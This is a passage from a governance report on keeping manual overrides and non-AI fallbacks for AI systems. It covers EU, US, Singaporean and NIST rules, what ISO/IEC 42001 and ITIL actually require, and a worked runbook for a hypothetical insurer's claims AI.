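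Keeping a fallback has drawbacks besides its cost. A business that keeps an old process available has to update two sets of forms, software and instructions each time its rules change. If it doesn't update the old set, staff may refuse valid claims during the next outage because they are following last year's rules. Managers may also put off fixing a poor AI system because staff can always work around it. And a fallback with weaker checks gives criminals a reason to wait for an outage or cause one.

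These objections are strong against duplicating every process in full, but weaker against keeping a small fallback for urgent work. The insurer would have to keep instructions current only for urgent claims, and it ought to be able to reach its own files without the AI anyway. Compensation from the supplier is a poor substitute for a fallback because, as Tauschek observes, the credits that service agreements may provide do not keep employees or applications working.

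Businesses could still disagree about borderline cases. A business that expects AI outages to stay short will see little reason to pay for more than a queue and a second supplier. One that expects more withdrawals or shutdowns will want people who can do the work. Short outages, withdrawals and shutdowns all happened in 2025 and 2026, but that period is too short to establish how often long interruptions will happen. For now, a fallback for every process is hard to justify. A fallback for the urgent part of a process is much easier to justify if delay quickly causes lasting harm and existing staff or software can do the work.

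### What the European Union requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a manual override for high-risk systems, but not a non-AI fallback. Its aim, as quoted by Kandikatla and Radeljić, is to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". A system that has halted safely may meet that aim even if the business can no longer serve its customers.

This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that suppliers need were late. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives two new dates:

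- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law covers.

An AI system can be vital to a business without being high-risk under the Act. Being a safety component of a product can make AI high-risk, but the European Union has clarified in the regulation that the supplier must intend the AI to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI meant solely for efficiency, automation or convenience does not qualify. A factory could depend on an AI that schedules all its machines, and Article 14 would not apply unless the system is high-risk for another reason.

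The same regulation softened the Act's rule on staff knowledge. Businesses originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to work with it, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding. Neither version would keep up a claims handler's skill at deciding claims without AI.

Financial firms in the EU must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), and those in the UK must follow their regulators' rules on impact tolerances. These general rules on operational resilience can apply to a service whether or not it uses AI, so an insurer in either place should consider them as well as AI law when it plans its fallbacks.

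### What American and Singaporean supervisors expect

American bank regulators ask for less. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It advises them to test and monitor their models and understand the models' limits, but it does not call for a manual override, a contingency plan or a non-AI method.

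The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they may act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. According to the consultancy KPMG, the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative AI and agents, so the exclusion may be temporary.

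A bank's fallback may itself count as a model under the Federal Reserve's guidance, which excludes simple arithmetic and fixed-rule software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A rule that holds every payment above $10,000 for review would probably fall outside the guidance, but it would probably cover an old statistical formula for predicting which borrowers will default, even though the formula is not AI in the ordinary sense.

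A bank that plans to fall back on such a formula should therefore keep testing it. The guidance says that banks generally validate a model before first using it, but accepts that an urgent business need may not allow this. In that case, they should take more account of the model's limitations and consider extra controls, such as restricting its use. This would give a bank some room to use an unvalidated model in an emergency, but the model would need closer supervision when staff may already be busy.

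Singapore's new guidelines go further. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's banks and insurers, published them on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). Institutions remain responsible for AI they buy from others. If they cannot reduce its risks to a level they are willing to accept, they should consider limiting, suspending or replacing it.

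The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that financial institutions should assess contingency plans for unexpected behaviour before deciding to use another company's AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) expects stronger controls where AI has a large effect on customers, as in lending decisions and insurance underwriting. Basic policies are enough for uses such as proofreading emails, where poor performance is unlikely to do serious harm.

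These expectations take effect in two stages. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists oversight and risk management systems for 7 October 2027, and controls over the AI's whole life cycle for 7 October 2028. The controls include human oversight, but neither newspaper reports a requirement for a non-AI method. An insurer with an unacceptable supplier could apparently switch to another AI supplier. But if it suspended the AI before finding a replacement, it would need a fallback or would have to queue the work.

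### NIST's voluntary framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the source that comes closest to calling for a non-AI method, but it is voluntary. One of the outcomes it lists, Manage 2.1, is that organisations consider "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" along with the resources needed to manage AI risks, in order to make harm less likely or less severe.

An organisation could consider a non-AI alternative without keeping it as a fallback. The insurer might compare its proposed AI with a program of fixed rules, conclude that the AI was better, and discard the program. It would then have nothing to use in an outage. The comparison would still be a good time to ask whether the program was worth keeping for emergencies.

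Govern 6.2 recommends contingency processes, though not necessarily non-AI ones, for failures or incidents in outside companies' data or AI systems that the organisation considers high-risk. Measure 2.6 recommends that organisations show a system can fail safely, particularly when operating beyond the limits of its knowledge. A system might fail safely simply by stopping, which would leave the work undone. NIST's advice on being able to deactivate an AI system is voluntary too.

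| Text | Manual override | Continuity or contingency plan | Non-AI method | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Required for high-risk systems | Not in this article | Not in this article | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US model risk guidance | Not requested | Not requested | Not requested | Guidance since April 2026, not enforceable in itself |
| Singapore's AI guidelines | Human oversight expected | Institutions assess plans before using outside AI | No requirement reported | Supervisory expectations from October 2027 and October 2028 |
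| NIST framework | Advice on deactivating systems | Advised for high-risk outside AI and data | Organisations consider alternatives | Voluntary |

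## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require on manual override?

People often claim that ISO/IEC 42001 requires a manual override. ISMS.online, a compliance software company, writes that control A.9.2 "insists" on named people with documented power to override, correct or pause an AI system.

Neither control A.9.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 nor its guidance mentions overrides. The full text is in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which adopts the standard without changes. The control is a single sentence requiring an organisation to "define and document the processes for the responsible use of AI systems". Its guidance covers deciding whether to use a particular AI system, and its examples are approvals, cost, approved sources and legal requirements.

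An organisation could therefore obtain a certificate without a manual override if its risk assessment gave no reason for one and no law or contract required one. But if it chooses an override to reduce a risk, the standard requires it to put the override in place and check that it works.

### Requirements, controls and guidance

Clauses 4 to 10, which apply to every organisation that wants a certificate, do not mention overrides. Their requirements, worded with "shall", deal with management: setting objectives, assessing risks, making sure staff are competent, auditing and correcting failures.

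Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures for keeping a risk at its present level or changing it. They also use "shall", but an organisation does not have to adopt them all. Under clause 6.1.3, it works out which controls it needs for its own risks, then checks them against Annex A for omissions. It can also add its own controls. It lists the necessary controls in a *Statement of Applicability* and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It can justify excluding a control if the risk assessment shows no need for it.

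Annex B explains how an organisation might carry out each control. Lecture slides in the University of Edinburgh's *Implementation of 42001* note that this guidance mostly uses "should" rather than "shall". Clause 6.1.3 only obliges organisations to consider the guidance, even though the annex's "normative" label makes it look compulsory. According to the annex's introduction, they do not have to document or justify leaving any of it out.

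| Part of the standard | Usual wording | What the organisation must do | Mentions of "override" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses 4 to 10 | "Shall" | Meet all of them | None |
| Annex A | "Shall" | Carry out the controls it selects and justify its selection | None |
| Annex B | "Should" or "can" | Consider the guidance | Two |

Even careful summaries can blur these differences. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* includes "human oversight" among its examples of Annex A controls, but no control has that name, and human oversight comes up only in the guidance. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, more accurately calls the standard "light on detail".

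### The two mentions of an override

The more important mention is in B.9.3, the guidance on setting objectives for responsible use. It recommends that an organisation decide at which stages of an AI system's life to include "meaningful human oversight". That oversight can include people who check the AI's outputs and have "authority to override decisions made by the AI system". An override is therefore one example of how to follow a recommendation, and the organisation may have reason to leave out the control that the recommendation belongs to.

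B.9.3 deals only with the authority to change decisions. It does not mention the technical means of changing them, or stopping the whole system.

The other mention is in B.8.2, which lists information that an organisation can give to users of an AI system. One item is "how and when to override the system". This would be useful to a claims handler, but it does not require the organisation to provide an override, and an organisation whose system had none could leave the item out.

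NIST has published a crosswalk, a table that matches its own AI framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The table can make the standard seem to cover more than it does. It matches NIST's outcome on monitoring plans, which include "appeal and override", to four parts of the standard, but none of them mentions an override, and B.9.3 is not among them. The crosswalk also gives some wrong titles, such as "Customers" for B.2.2, which is about AI policy. It is useful for finding related passages, but a match does not mean that the passages are equivalent.

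### When an override becomes binding

An organisation commits itself to having a manual override if it chooses one as a control. Clause 8.1 then requires it to implement the override and monitor its effectiveness, and clause 8.3 requires it to verify that its whole risk treatment plan is effective. If the override does not work, the organisation must review and update the plan.

A supplier's instructions can have a similar effect. Control A.9.4 requires an organisation to use an AI system in line with its intended uses and accompanying documentation. The control does not itself require human approval, but if the insurer adopts it and the supplier's manual requires a person to approve every refusal, the insurer has to arrange for that.

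The duty to provide an override can also come from outside the standard, for example from the EU's rules on high-risk systems or a customer contract. Clause 4.2 requires an organisation to identify the relevant requirements of customers, regulators and others, and to determine which of them it will address through its AI management system. Its AI policy must commit it to meeting the requirements that apply to it. An insurer legally required to provide an override could not sensibly leave it out of its Statement of Applicability on the grounds that its own risk assessment found no need.

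Without any of these, managers can accept the risk. Clause 6.1.3 requires the organisation to get designated management's approval for the risks that remain after treatment. An auditor could question an assessment that treated wrong refusals as harmless, because the assessment method has to produce valid and consistent results. However, the standard sets no level of risk above which an override is compulsory.

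### Does the standard require a non-AI fallback?

The standard does not require a non-AI fallback, and its guidance does not recommend one. The closest passage, B.6.2.7 on technical documentation, recommends documenting a plan for managing failures. The plan can include "rollback", turning off some of the AI's features, and notifying customers and users of changes. Rollback normally means going back to an earlier version of the AI, and turning features off leaves the claims undecided.

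Some other passages might lead an organisation to consider a fallback. B.9.3 includes "robustness and redundancy" among possible objectives, although a second AI supplier would also provide redundancy. B.5.3, on documenting the effects of an AI system, suggests recording predictable failures, which would include outages, and the measures taken to mitigate them. B.6.2.6 recommends considering the performance of non-AI systems or processes when deciding how well the AI should perform. The insurer could follow this advice by recording how accurately its 60 handlers used to decide claims, but it would not have to keep any of the handlers.

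NIST's crosswalk could also mislead readers here. It matches the outcome on non-AI alternatives to clause 7.1, a general duty to provide resources for the management system, and to B.4.2, which covers documenting the resources the AI uses. It matches contingency processes for third-party AI to B.10.2 and B.10.3, which cover allocating responsibilities and managing suppliers. None of these four provisions calls for a non-AI method.

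The insurer's objectives may determine whether it discusses a fallback at all. Clause 6.1.2 requires it to identify risks that help or hinder its AI objectives. If one objective is to decide every urgent claim on the day it arrives, the insurer must assess the risk of an outage. It might leave outages out if its only objectives are fairness and privacy, since an outage threatens neither.

The best place for a fallback may be a separate business continuity system. Annex D encourages organisations to combine AI management with other management standards and describes how to do so for information security, privacy and quality. Neither Annex D nor the bibliography mentions ISO 22301, the business continuity standard, but Annex D's list is only a set of examples, so the insurer can still use it. The insurer could then record the fallback as an additional control in its Statement of Applicability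 and refer to the continuity plan for details.

### The insurer's override

Suppose the insurer's AI refuses 30 of the 240 urgent claims each day, and checks show that two of those refusals are typically wrong. The insurer's risk assessment might describe the risk as "the AI refuses a valid urgent claim, and the customer has nowhere safe to sleep". Clause 6.1.2 requires the insurer to consider the consequences for customers as well as for itself, estimate the likelihood where it can, and compare the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If those criteria allow at most one such refusal a month, two a day is far above the limit. Clause 6.1.4 requires the insurer to assess the AI's effects on people separately and take the results into account.

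The insurer could reduce the risk by forbidding the AI to refuse urgent claims or by testing it more thoroughly. Suppose it instead requires a handler to review every urgent refusal before the customer is told, and allows the handler to reverse the refusal. A handler who decides 40 claims in an eight-hour day spends 12 minutes on each, so 30 reviews would take six hours. The insurer also authorizes the claims manager to stop the AI. Annex A contains no control for either decision, so the insurer writes its own controls and lists them in its Statement of Applicability.

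The insurer then needs to give people the authority to act. Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign and communicate responsibilities and authorities for relevant roles, and control A.3.2 extends this to AI. The guidance on A.3.2 lists human oversight as an area that may need defined roles. The insurer can give the power to stop the AI to a role, such as "the claims manager on duty", instead of a named person, but it would be wise to designate a deputy as well.

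The insurer depends on its supplier for the technical means of override. The guidance on designing AI systems (B.6.1.3) covers "processes and tools" for human oversight, but an insurer that only buys AI may have a good reason to exclude the control on design. It can use the controls on suppliers instead. Under A.10.2, it has to make sure that responsibilities are divided between itself and its supplier, which is a good chance to settle who can switch the AI off and how quickly. Under A.10.3, it needs a process to make sure that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI. For example, it could reject a system that sends refusals to customers before a handler can see them. The related guidance recommends getting adequate documentation from the supplier and requiring corrective action if the AI does not perform as intended.

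Three other controls cover how the insurer uses the AI after buying it. The insurer could record "a person checks every urgent refusal" as an objective under A.9.3 and include the steps for handlers in the process it documents under A.9.2. It would check under A.9.4 that these steps agree with the supplier's instructions.

Clause 7.2, which every certified organisation must meet, covers competence. The insurer has to determine what skills people need if their work affects its "AI performance", make sure they have those skills through education, training or experience, and keep evidence. Control A.4.6 adds a record of the people who help run the AI and their skills. The standard defines performance as the results of using AI systems and of the management system itself. A handler who reverses the AI's refusals clearly affects the results of using it, but it is less clear that the clause covers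 her ability to decide claims when the AI is switched off. The insurer can remove the doubt by making the fallback one of its controls and stating what skills the fallback requires.

Control A.6.2.8 requires the insurer to decide when to keep event logs, and to keep them at least while the AI is in use. The guidance suggests recording the date and time of each use, the data the AI worked on, and any outputs outside its intended range. It does not suggest recording overrides, so the insurer should add the AI's original decision, the handler's decision, her name and her reason. The insurer also needs a separate record for times when the AI is off, since the minimum in A.6.2.8 does not cover them.

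Control A.6.2.6 calls for monitoring, repairs, updates and support while the AI is in operation. The insurer can use the log for the monitoring. If the AI makes two wrong refusals a day, handlers should reverse about 44 in a month of 22 working days. If they reversed none, either the AI has improved or they are approving refusals without reading them, and the insurer needs to find out which. If they reversed 200, the AI may have got worse, and the manager may have to stop it.

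If she does stop it, everyone who uses it needs to know. Under control A.8.4, the insurer must have a plan for communicating incidents to users. The guidance allows the insurer to include this plan in its ordinary incident management, so handlers could learn that the AI is off the same way they learn that the email system is down.

Finally, clause 9.2 requires the insurer to run internal audits at planned intervals. The audits must check whether the insurer follows the standard and its own rules, and whether the management system is "effectively implemented and maintained". The clause does not set a frequency or a method. A good internal auditor might choose ten overrides from the log and trace each one to the letter the customer received. She might also watch a handler reverse a test refusal, and ask the manager to stop a test copy of the AI.

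### What an auditor could accept

An audit that relied mainly on documents could miss serious faults in the override.

| Evidence the insurer shows | How the override could still fail |
|---|---|
| A policy lets handlers reverse refusals | The AI sends the refusal before a handler opens the claim |
| A chart gives the manager on duty the power to stop the AI | Only the IT department has the password, and it closes at 5 p.m. |
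| The supplier's manual describes a stop function | The insurer's version of the software does not include it |
| All 12 handlers have training certificates | The course taught them to use the AI's screens, not to decide a claim without its recommendation |
| A log contains every override | Nobody compares the number of overrides with the number of wrong refusals |
| The internal audit found no problems | The auditor read the policy and never saw anyone use the override |

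A demanding auditor would have grounds to object to most of these. Clauses 8.1, 8.3 and 9.2 all refer to effectiveness, which the standard defines as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. An override that nobody can operate is not effective under that definition.

But under the definition, much depends on what the insurer planned. If the insurer writes the control as "handlers have authority to override the AI", a signed policy may be enough to show that it has achieved the planned result. If it instead writes "a handler reviews every urgent refusal within two hours, before the customer receives it, and can reverse it on screen", an auditor can compare times in the log and ask for a demonstration. The second version makes the certificate harder to keep, which gives some businesses a reason to prefer the first.

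An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may not cover an insurer's claims department. Clause 4.3 lets an organisation decide what its AI management system covers, if it considers its circumstances and the relevant requirements and documents the result. An insurer could include the AI that writes its advertisements and leave out the AI that decides its claims. Anyone who relies on the certificate should check its scope first.

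### What certifiers must do

In July 2025, ISO and IEC published a separate standard for the companies that issue certificates. ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), adds rules on AI to an older standard for certifiers of all kinds of management systems.

Several of its rules affect how well an audit team could judge an override. Each auditor must have at least four years of full-time practical experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI. The team must collectively know all the Annex A controls and how organisations implement them. Each member must also know the usual processes and risks in the client's line of business, so a team auditing the insurer should understand why a wrongly refused urgent claim matters.

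The audit team must also be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people to the relevant part of the management system. For example, the team might find a complaint from a family that spent three nights in a car after the AI refused their claim. The auditors should be able to work out whether the handler lacked the authority to reverse the refusal, the means to do it, or the training to notice the mistake.

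Audit team leaders must have experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because the market for these audits is still young, ISO/IEC accepts three information security audits instead until the end of 2027. Some teams may therefore know much more about information security than about people overriding an AI.

Certifiers may not advise their clients on AI management or carry out their internal audits, even under another name. They can point out that the insurer's override is too slow, but they cannot recommend a specific fix. This protects their independence, but the insurer has to design the override itself or pay someone else to help.

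If the insurer wants to keep some records confidential, such as claims files with medical details or the log of overrides, it must tell the certifier before the audit. The certifier must then decide whether it can audit the system properly without them. If it cannot, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access.

The certificate must identify the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on. A hospital or employer that buys insurance could ask to see that version and check whether the controls include an override. The insurer does not have to publish it, since the standard only requires organisations to make their necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", but a refusal would be informative. The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the insurer to label its products, processes or services. It covers how the insurer manages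 AI, so the insurer cannot use it to advertise its claims AI as certified.

### Related standards on human control

ISO and IEC address human control more directly in other documents. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of AI systems, covers whether someone outside a system can intervene in its operation. This is more relevant to the technical means of an override than anything in ISO/IEC 42001.

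A newer document, ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, extends that specification. According to its summary, it covers human control and monitoring throughout an AI system's life and applies to organisations of all types. Public consultation on an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), ran until 16 February 2026. By June, ISO's website listed the document as "under publication", with up to seven weeks of production work left, so it may have been published since. It should help the insurer design an override, but as guidance, it will not add a requirement to ISO/IEC 42001.

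European standards bodies are drafting a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, that may be stricter. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as containing requirements as well as guidance. It is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so an insurer that buys its AI might benefit chiefly through its supplier. The British standards body, BSI, released the draft for comment on 30 July as *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the requirements could still change before publication.

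## How do ITIL practices turn a fallback into a working procedure?

ISO/IEC 42001 can require an insurer to check that its override works, but it does not describe what staff should do when the AI stops responding. For that, the insurer can draw on ITIL, which divides the running of digital services into *practices*, such as detecting failures, restoring services and approving changes. The insurer can combine several of these into a procedure for switching to its fallback and later back to the AI.

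### What ITIL is, and what Version 5 says about AI

ITIL is guidance, so organisations cannot be certified for following it, though individuals can earn a certificate by passing an exam. According to PeopleCert's *ITIL AI Governance*, the AI governance exam is open-book and has 40 multiple-choice questions, with a pass mark of 70 per cent. An IT manager's certificate is therefore little evidence that her company has a fallback. ITIL doesn't require particular job titles either. AXELOS's *Service continuity management* (2020), the ITIL 4 guide to the practice most relevant here, tells readers not to treat the roles it describes as mandatory, "or even recommended".

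An organisation can be certified against ISO/IEC 20000-1, which sets requirements for service management, or ISO 22301, which sets them for business continuity. ITIL can supply working methods for both. AXELOS takes its steps for a business impact analysis from ISO 22301, though it quotes definitions from the 2012 edition, which ISO has since replaced. *Governing AI in organizations*, an article on ITIL's website, mentions guidance by Gabriel Espinoza of Apex Systems that combines ITIL's model of AI capabilities with ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 20000-1.

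The current edition is Version 5, which PeopleCert announced on 29 January 2026, according to ILX Group's *Introducing ITIL® (Version 5)* (2026). Jouravlev and Griffith call it "AI-native", meaning that they wrote it with AI use and governance in mind. A publication on AI governance is separate from the core guidance. In *ITIL AI Governance (Version 5)*, Burby, a service manager at Mars, says he learned from that publication that an AI system that could affect the whole organisation needs human oversight and, when necessary, an "off" button. He does not discuss how work would continue once the AI was switched off.

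### Manual work as a recovery option

Older ITIL material mentioned manual work openly. mITSM's *IT Service Continuity Management*, a German consultancy's summary of the older process, lists these recovery options:

- do nothing
- fall back to a manual system
- make a mutual agreement with another organisation
- recover within 24 hours, in 24 to 72 hours, or in more than 72 hours, using spare systems at different stages of readiness
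- combine several of these.

The newer lists leave out the manual system. AXELOS gives six strategies from the Business Continuity Institute, a professional body: diversification, replication, standby, buying what is needed after the incident, subcontracting and doing nothing. The unofficial ITIL v5 Compass names three kinds of standby and reciprocal arrangements. An insurer could follow either list and end up with three AI suppliers but nobody able to decide a claim without AI. Neither list rules out a manual fallback, and AXELOS mentions "alternative methods of service provision" elsewhere, but the insurer will probably have to add the option itself.

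The ITIL 4 guide recommends that a plan have three parts: a response plan for limiting the damage, a recovery plan for getting an acceptable service running, and a plan for returning to normal. It also suggests expressing the minimum service as a list of functions, a group of users or a number of transactions. The insurer's existing objective of deciding all 240 urgent claims on the day they arrive fits this format well.

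### One failure, five practices

A failure of Microsoft's email service on 12 and 13 November 2026 involved all the practices that a fallback depends on, and it also disrupted AI tools. Daily Maverick's *Microsoft scrambles as Outlook inbox goes dark* (2026) reports that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, could not reach users' work data. Anthropic's connection to Microsoft mail and calendars returned errors for many requests, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. If an insurer used AI to read claims from an inbox, the AI might have kept working but been unable to get the claims.

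*Monitoring and event management* is the practice of watching services and recording selected changes in their state. Microsoft says the disruption began at 16:17 UTC. Business Today's *Microsoft 365 disruption hits 74 countries; Outlook, Teams and Copilot knocked offline* puts the first rise in complaints to Downdetector at about 17:25, and Daily Maverick reports that Microsoft publicly acknowledged the problem at about 18:00. A business could have learned of the failure sooner from a small program that sent a test email every few minutes and raised an alarm if it did not arrive.

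*Incident management* aims to restore normal service as quickly as possible, and staff apply the workaround in the meantime. Microsoft's customers could not repair Microsoft's servers, so they could only use workarounds. CNA's *Faxes, phones and Bluetooth* describes several. Euronext, which runs seven European stock exchanges, told listed companies to phone and verified callers' identities. A financial firm in Taiwan confirmed trades by fax. Aviva, a British insurer announcing its results that day, sent out alternative phone numbers and moved recordings by Bluetooth. Its chief executive said it had tested an outage of similar scale about two weeks earlier. HSBC reminded staff not to use personal email or WhatsApp, which suggests that a workaround should name the permitted channels before staff choose their own.

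*Service continuity management* takes over if the harm passes a threshold, which AXELOS recommends defining clearly. Under its guidance, support staff alert a crisis team, which decides whether to invoke the continuity plan. HSBC and Barclays activated internal teams to assess the impact, but most of their client services were unaffected, so they may have had no reason to invoke a continuity plan. Some British police forces had more reason to do so. According to KSL's *Microsoft outage shows the risks of relying on a single technology provider*, they could not receive crime reports online and asked people with urgent requests to phone.

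*Problem management* looks for the cause, which may take much longer than finding a workaround. Microsoft first suspected heavy demand, then found that servers had dropped out and overloaded the rest, and next suspected the component that checked the servers' health. Its *Post Incident Report* (2026) eventually attributed the failure to a hidden software defect that appeared only when reduced capacity, extra traffic from Teams and the North American peak coincided. Someone at Aviva with a list of phone numbers didn't need to know the cause, but Microsoft's engineers did, because the restarted servers were liable to fail again until they removed the defect.

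*Change enablement*, the practice of assessing a change's risk and authorising it, applies to bringing a failed system back. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) describes how engineers took each server out of service, restarted it, applied a correction, restarted it again and returned it to use. They worked in groups because waiting traffic had immediately overwhelmed servers that came back, as a Microsoft executive explained in ABC Audio's *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026).

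The defect had itself arrived through an approved change. Microsoft began installing the faulty fix in July and saw no trouble for more than three months, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Its load tests had missed the defect because they used different traffic and weaker machines. The case is a warning about pre-approval, which Burby notes a change can receive once it has happened several times and staff consider it low-risk. Pre-approval saves time on routine work, but an insurer should not pre-approve its AI's return after a failure, even if earlier returns went smoothly, because the next failure may have a different cause.

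### Where AI fits badly

These practices suit an outage because staff can usually agree when the service stopped and when it started again. Silent degradation has no such times because the service never stops. ITIL 4 counts an unplanned drop in a service's quality as an incident, so the claims department could still report one. But monitoring records only the changes someone has chosen to record, so the insurer has to define an event for changes in the AI's answers, not just for their failure to arrive.

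The continuity practice fits even less well, because AXELOS defines a disaster as a sudden event that causes great damage or serious loss. Suppose the insurer's AI normally gets 2 per cent of decisions wrong and the rate gradually rises to 4 per cent. That adds 48 wrong decisions a day, or 1,440 over 30 working days, without any sudden event. An outage that delayed 2,160 ordinary claims by a day would be much easier to recognise as a disaster, though it would probably do less harm.

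AXELOS includes the failure of a strategic partner in its typical list of disasters but usually leaves out political and market events. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was both a supplier's failure and a political event, so people could disagree about whether it counts as a disaster. The insurer can avoid that argument when a model is withdrawn by including "our supplier withdraws the model, for any reason" in its own list.

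The insurer also cannot inspect its supplier's model, and the supplier may change the model or the servers without asking. Those changes will appear in the insurer's schedule only if the supplier announces them. ITIL does allow for slow investigations. Its Version 5 definition of problem management, quoted in ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained* (2026), includes managing workarounds and known errors. A workaround can therefore stay in place while the cause remains unknown, provided the insurer has enough people to keep running it.

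### The insurer's runbook: triggers and authority

The insurer's runbook has to set all this out as instructions a tired person can follow. Suppose the AI also decides the few claims that arrive overnight, and a claims manager, a deputy, a handler and an IT engineer are always on call.

| Trigger | Action | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI returns no decisions for 10 minutes | Handlers take urgent claims, and ordinary claims wait | Any handler or the IT engineer |
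| Five or more decisions in the daily sample of 50 are wrong | Stop the AI and hold its unsent refusals and payments | Claims manager on duty |
| The AI sends one payment to a wrong account | Stop the AI and hold all payments | Any handler or the IT engineer |
| Sixty urgent claims are waiting, the AI has been gone for a full working day, or the supplier withdraws the model | Invoke the continuity plan | Claims manager on duty, then the deputy |

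The ten-minute limit is short because a false alarm does little harm. About 50 claims arrive in ten minutes of the working day, five of them urgent, and the handlers can return to their other work if the AI recovers. Conventional software can also make this switch automatically. Sixty urgent claims are an hour's work for all 12 handlers, so a queue that long suggests they are falling behind. After a full day without the AI, the insurer needs to start looking for more handlers.

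The limit of five wrong decisions is a compromise. At the normal error rate of 2 per cent, a random sample of 50 contains one wrong decision on average, and five or more only about once in 300 working days. If the rate rose to 10 per cent, the sample would reach the limit on 57 per cent of days, so the insurer would probably notice within two days. But if the rate only doubled to 4 per cent, reaching the limit would take 20 working days on average. A lower limit would catch this smaller rise sooner, but would also stop the AI more often when it was working normally. Checking the sample already takes ten hours of handlers' time a day, at 12 minutes a claim, so a much larger sample would be expensive.

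ITIL 4 usually leaves the decision to invoke the plan to a crisis team of senior managers, who would be hard to assemble at 2 a.m. The insurer's runbook therefore lets the on-call claims manager invoke it on her own. If she does not answer within 15 minutes, the engineer rings the deputy. If neither answers, the engineer may stop the AI and hold payments, but may not approve claims or change the rules for deciding them. Few claims are waiting at that hour, so the engineer should stop the AI when in doubt. The senior managers can meet in the morning to decide on expensive measures such as hiring temporary handlers.

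### The first half-hour

Older ITIL material has a document for this stage. IT Process Maps calls it an invocation guideline, and its most important content is the first steps for the support staff who learn of a suspected disaster. The insurer's version has six:

1. Write down the time and what has gone wrong.
2. Stop the AI from sending refusals and payments. Keep accepting new claims.
3. Ring the claims manager on duty, using the printed list.
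4. Test the insurer's own connection and read the supplier's status page. Do not wait for the supplier to confirm the fault.
5. Save a list of claims that the AI has started but not finished, with their payment numbers.
6. Tell the handlers which claims to take first.

If the AI has only stopped responding, the engineer may also try a second AI supplier. The runbook forbids this after wrong decisions or payments until someone has ruled out the insurer's own data and instructions as the cause.

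Conventional software identifies urgent claims from the customer's answer to a question on the claim form about whether they have a safe place to sleep. If that software has also failed, a handler asks the question by phone. Overnight, the on-call handler may approve a hotel room costing up to $300 once she has found the customer on the list of current policies. She leaves the rest of the claim for the morning.

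### Working without the failed systems

A runbook is useless if staff can open it only through the system that has failed. During the Microsoft outage, even Microsoft's public status page briefly went offline. Daily Maverick reports that Teams calls largely worked while calendars did not, and that stored files stayed accessible. A business could have read a runbook kept among those files, but might not have known whom to call if its on-call rota was in a shared calendar. The next outage may affect different services. AXELOS advises keeping invocation instructions within reach of key staff both in and away from the office. The insurer gives each person on call a printed copy of the runbook and keeps another on a laptop that works without a network. Staff should be able to search the runbook without an AI assistant.

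The same laptop holds an encrypted list of policies, customers' phone numbers and payment limits. How often the list should be refreshed depends on the *recovery point objective*, the amount of recent data, measured in time, that a business can accept losing. AXELOS gives the example of a shop that takes 100 orders an hour and cannot accept losing 200, and sets its objective at two hours. Strictly, the shop should save its orders slightly more often than that. The insurer receives 300 claims an hour, so with hourly copies it could lose 300 claims, 30 of them urgent. It copies new claims every ten minutes but policies only at midnight. The list therefore lacks policies bought since midnight, so a handler who cannot find a policy must ask when the customer bought it before she refuses the claim.

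Handlers record each decision on a numbered form, on paper or on the laptop. They enter the claim number, the time, their name, the evidence they saw, their decision and reason, the amount, and whether they have told the customer. The form number is also the claim's unique payment number.

The insurer writes its messages to customers in advance and can send them by text or post them on its website if email is down. The message for ordinary claims might read: "We have your claim and will decide it within ten working days. Please do not send it again. If you have nowhere safe to stay tonight, ring this number." The request not to resend will prevent some duplicates, though probably not all. Criminals may also send fake messages during an outage, so the insurer can advise customers to check unexpected messages by ringing the number printed on their policy. Maersk, the shipping group, gave similar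 advice in November, when it urged customers to verify any unexpected communication about the failure with their local representative.

### Bringing the AI back

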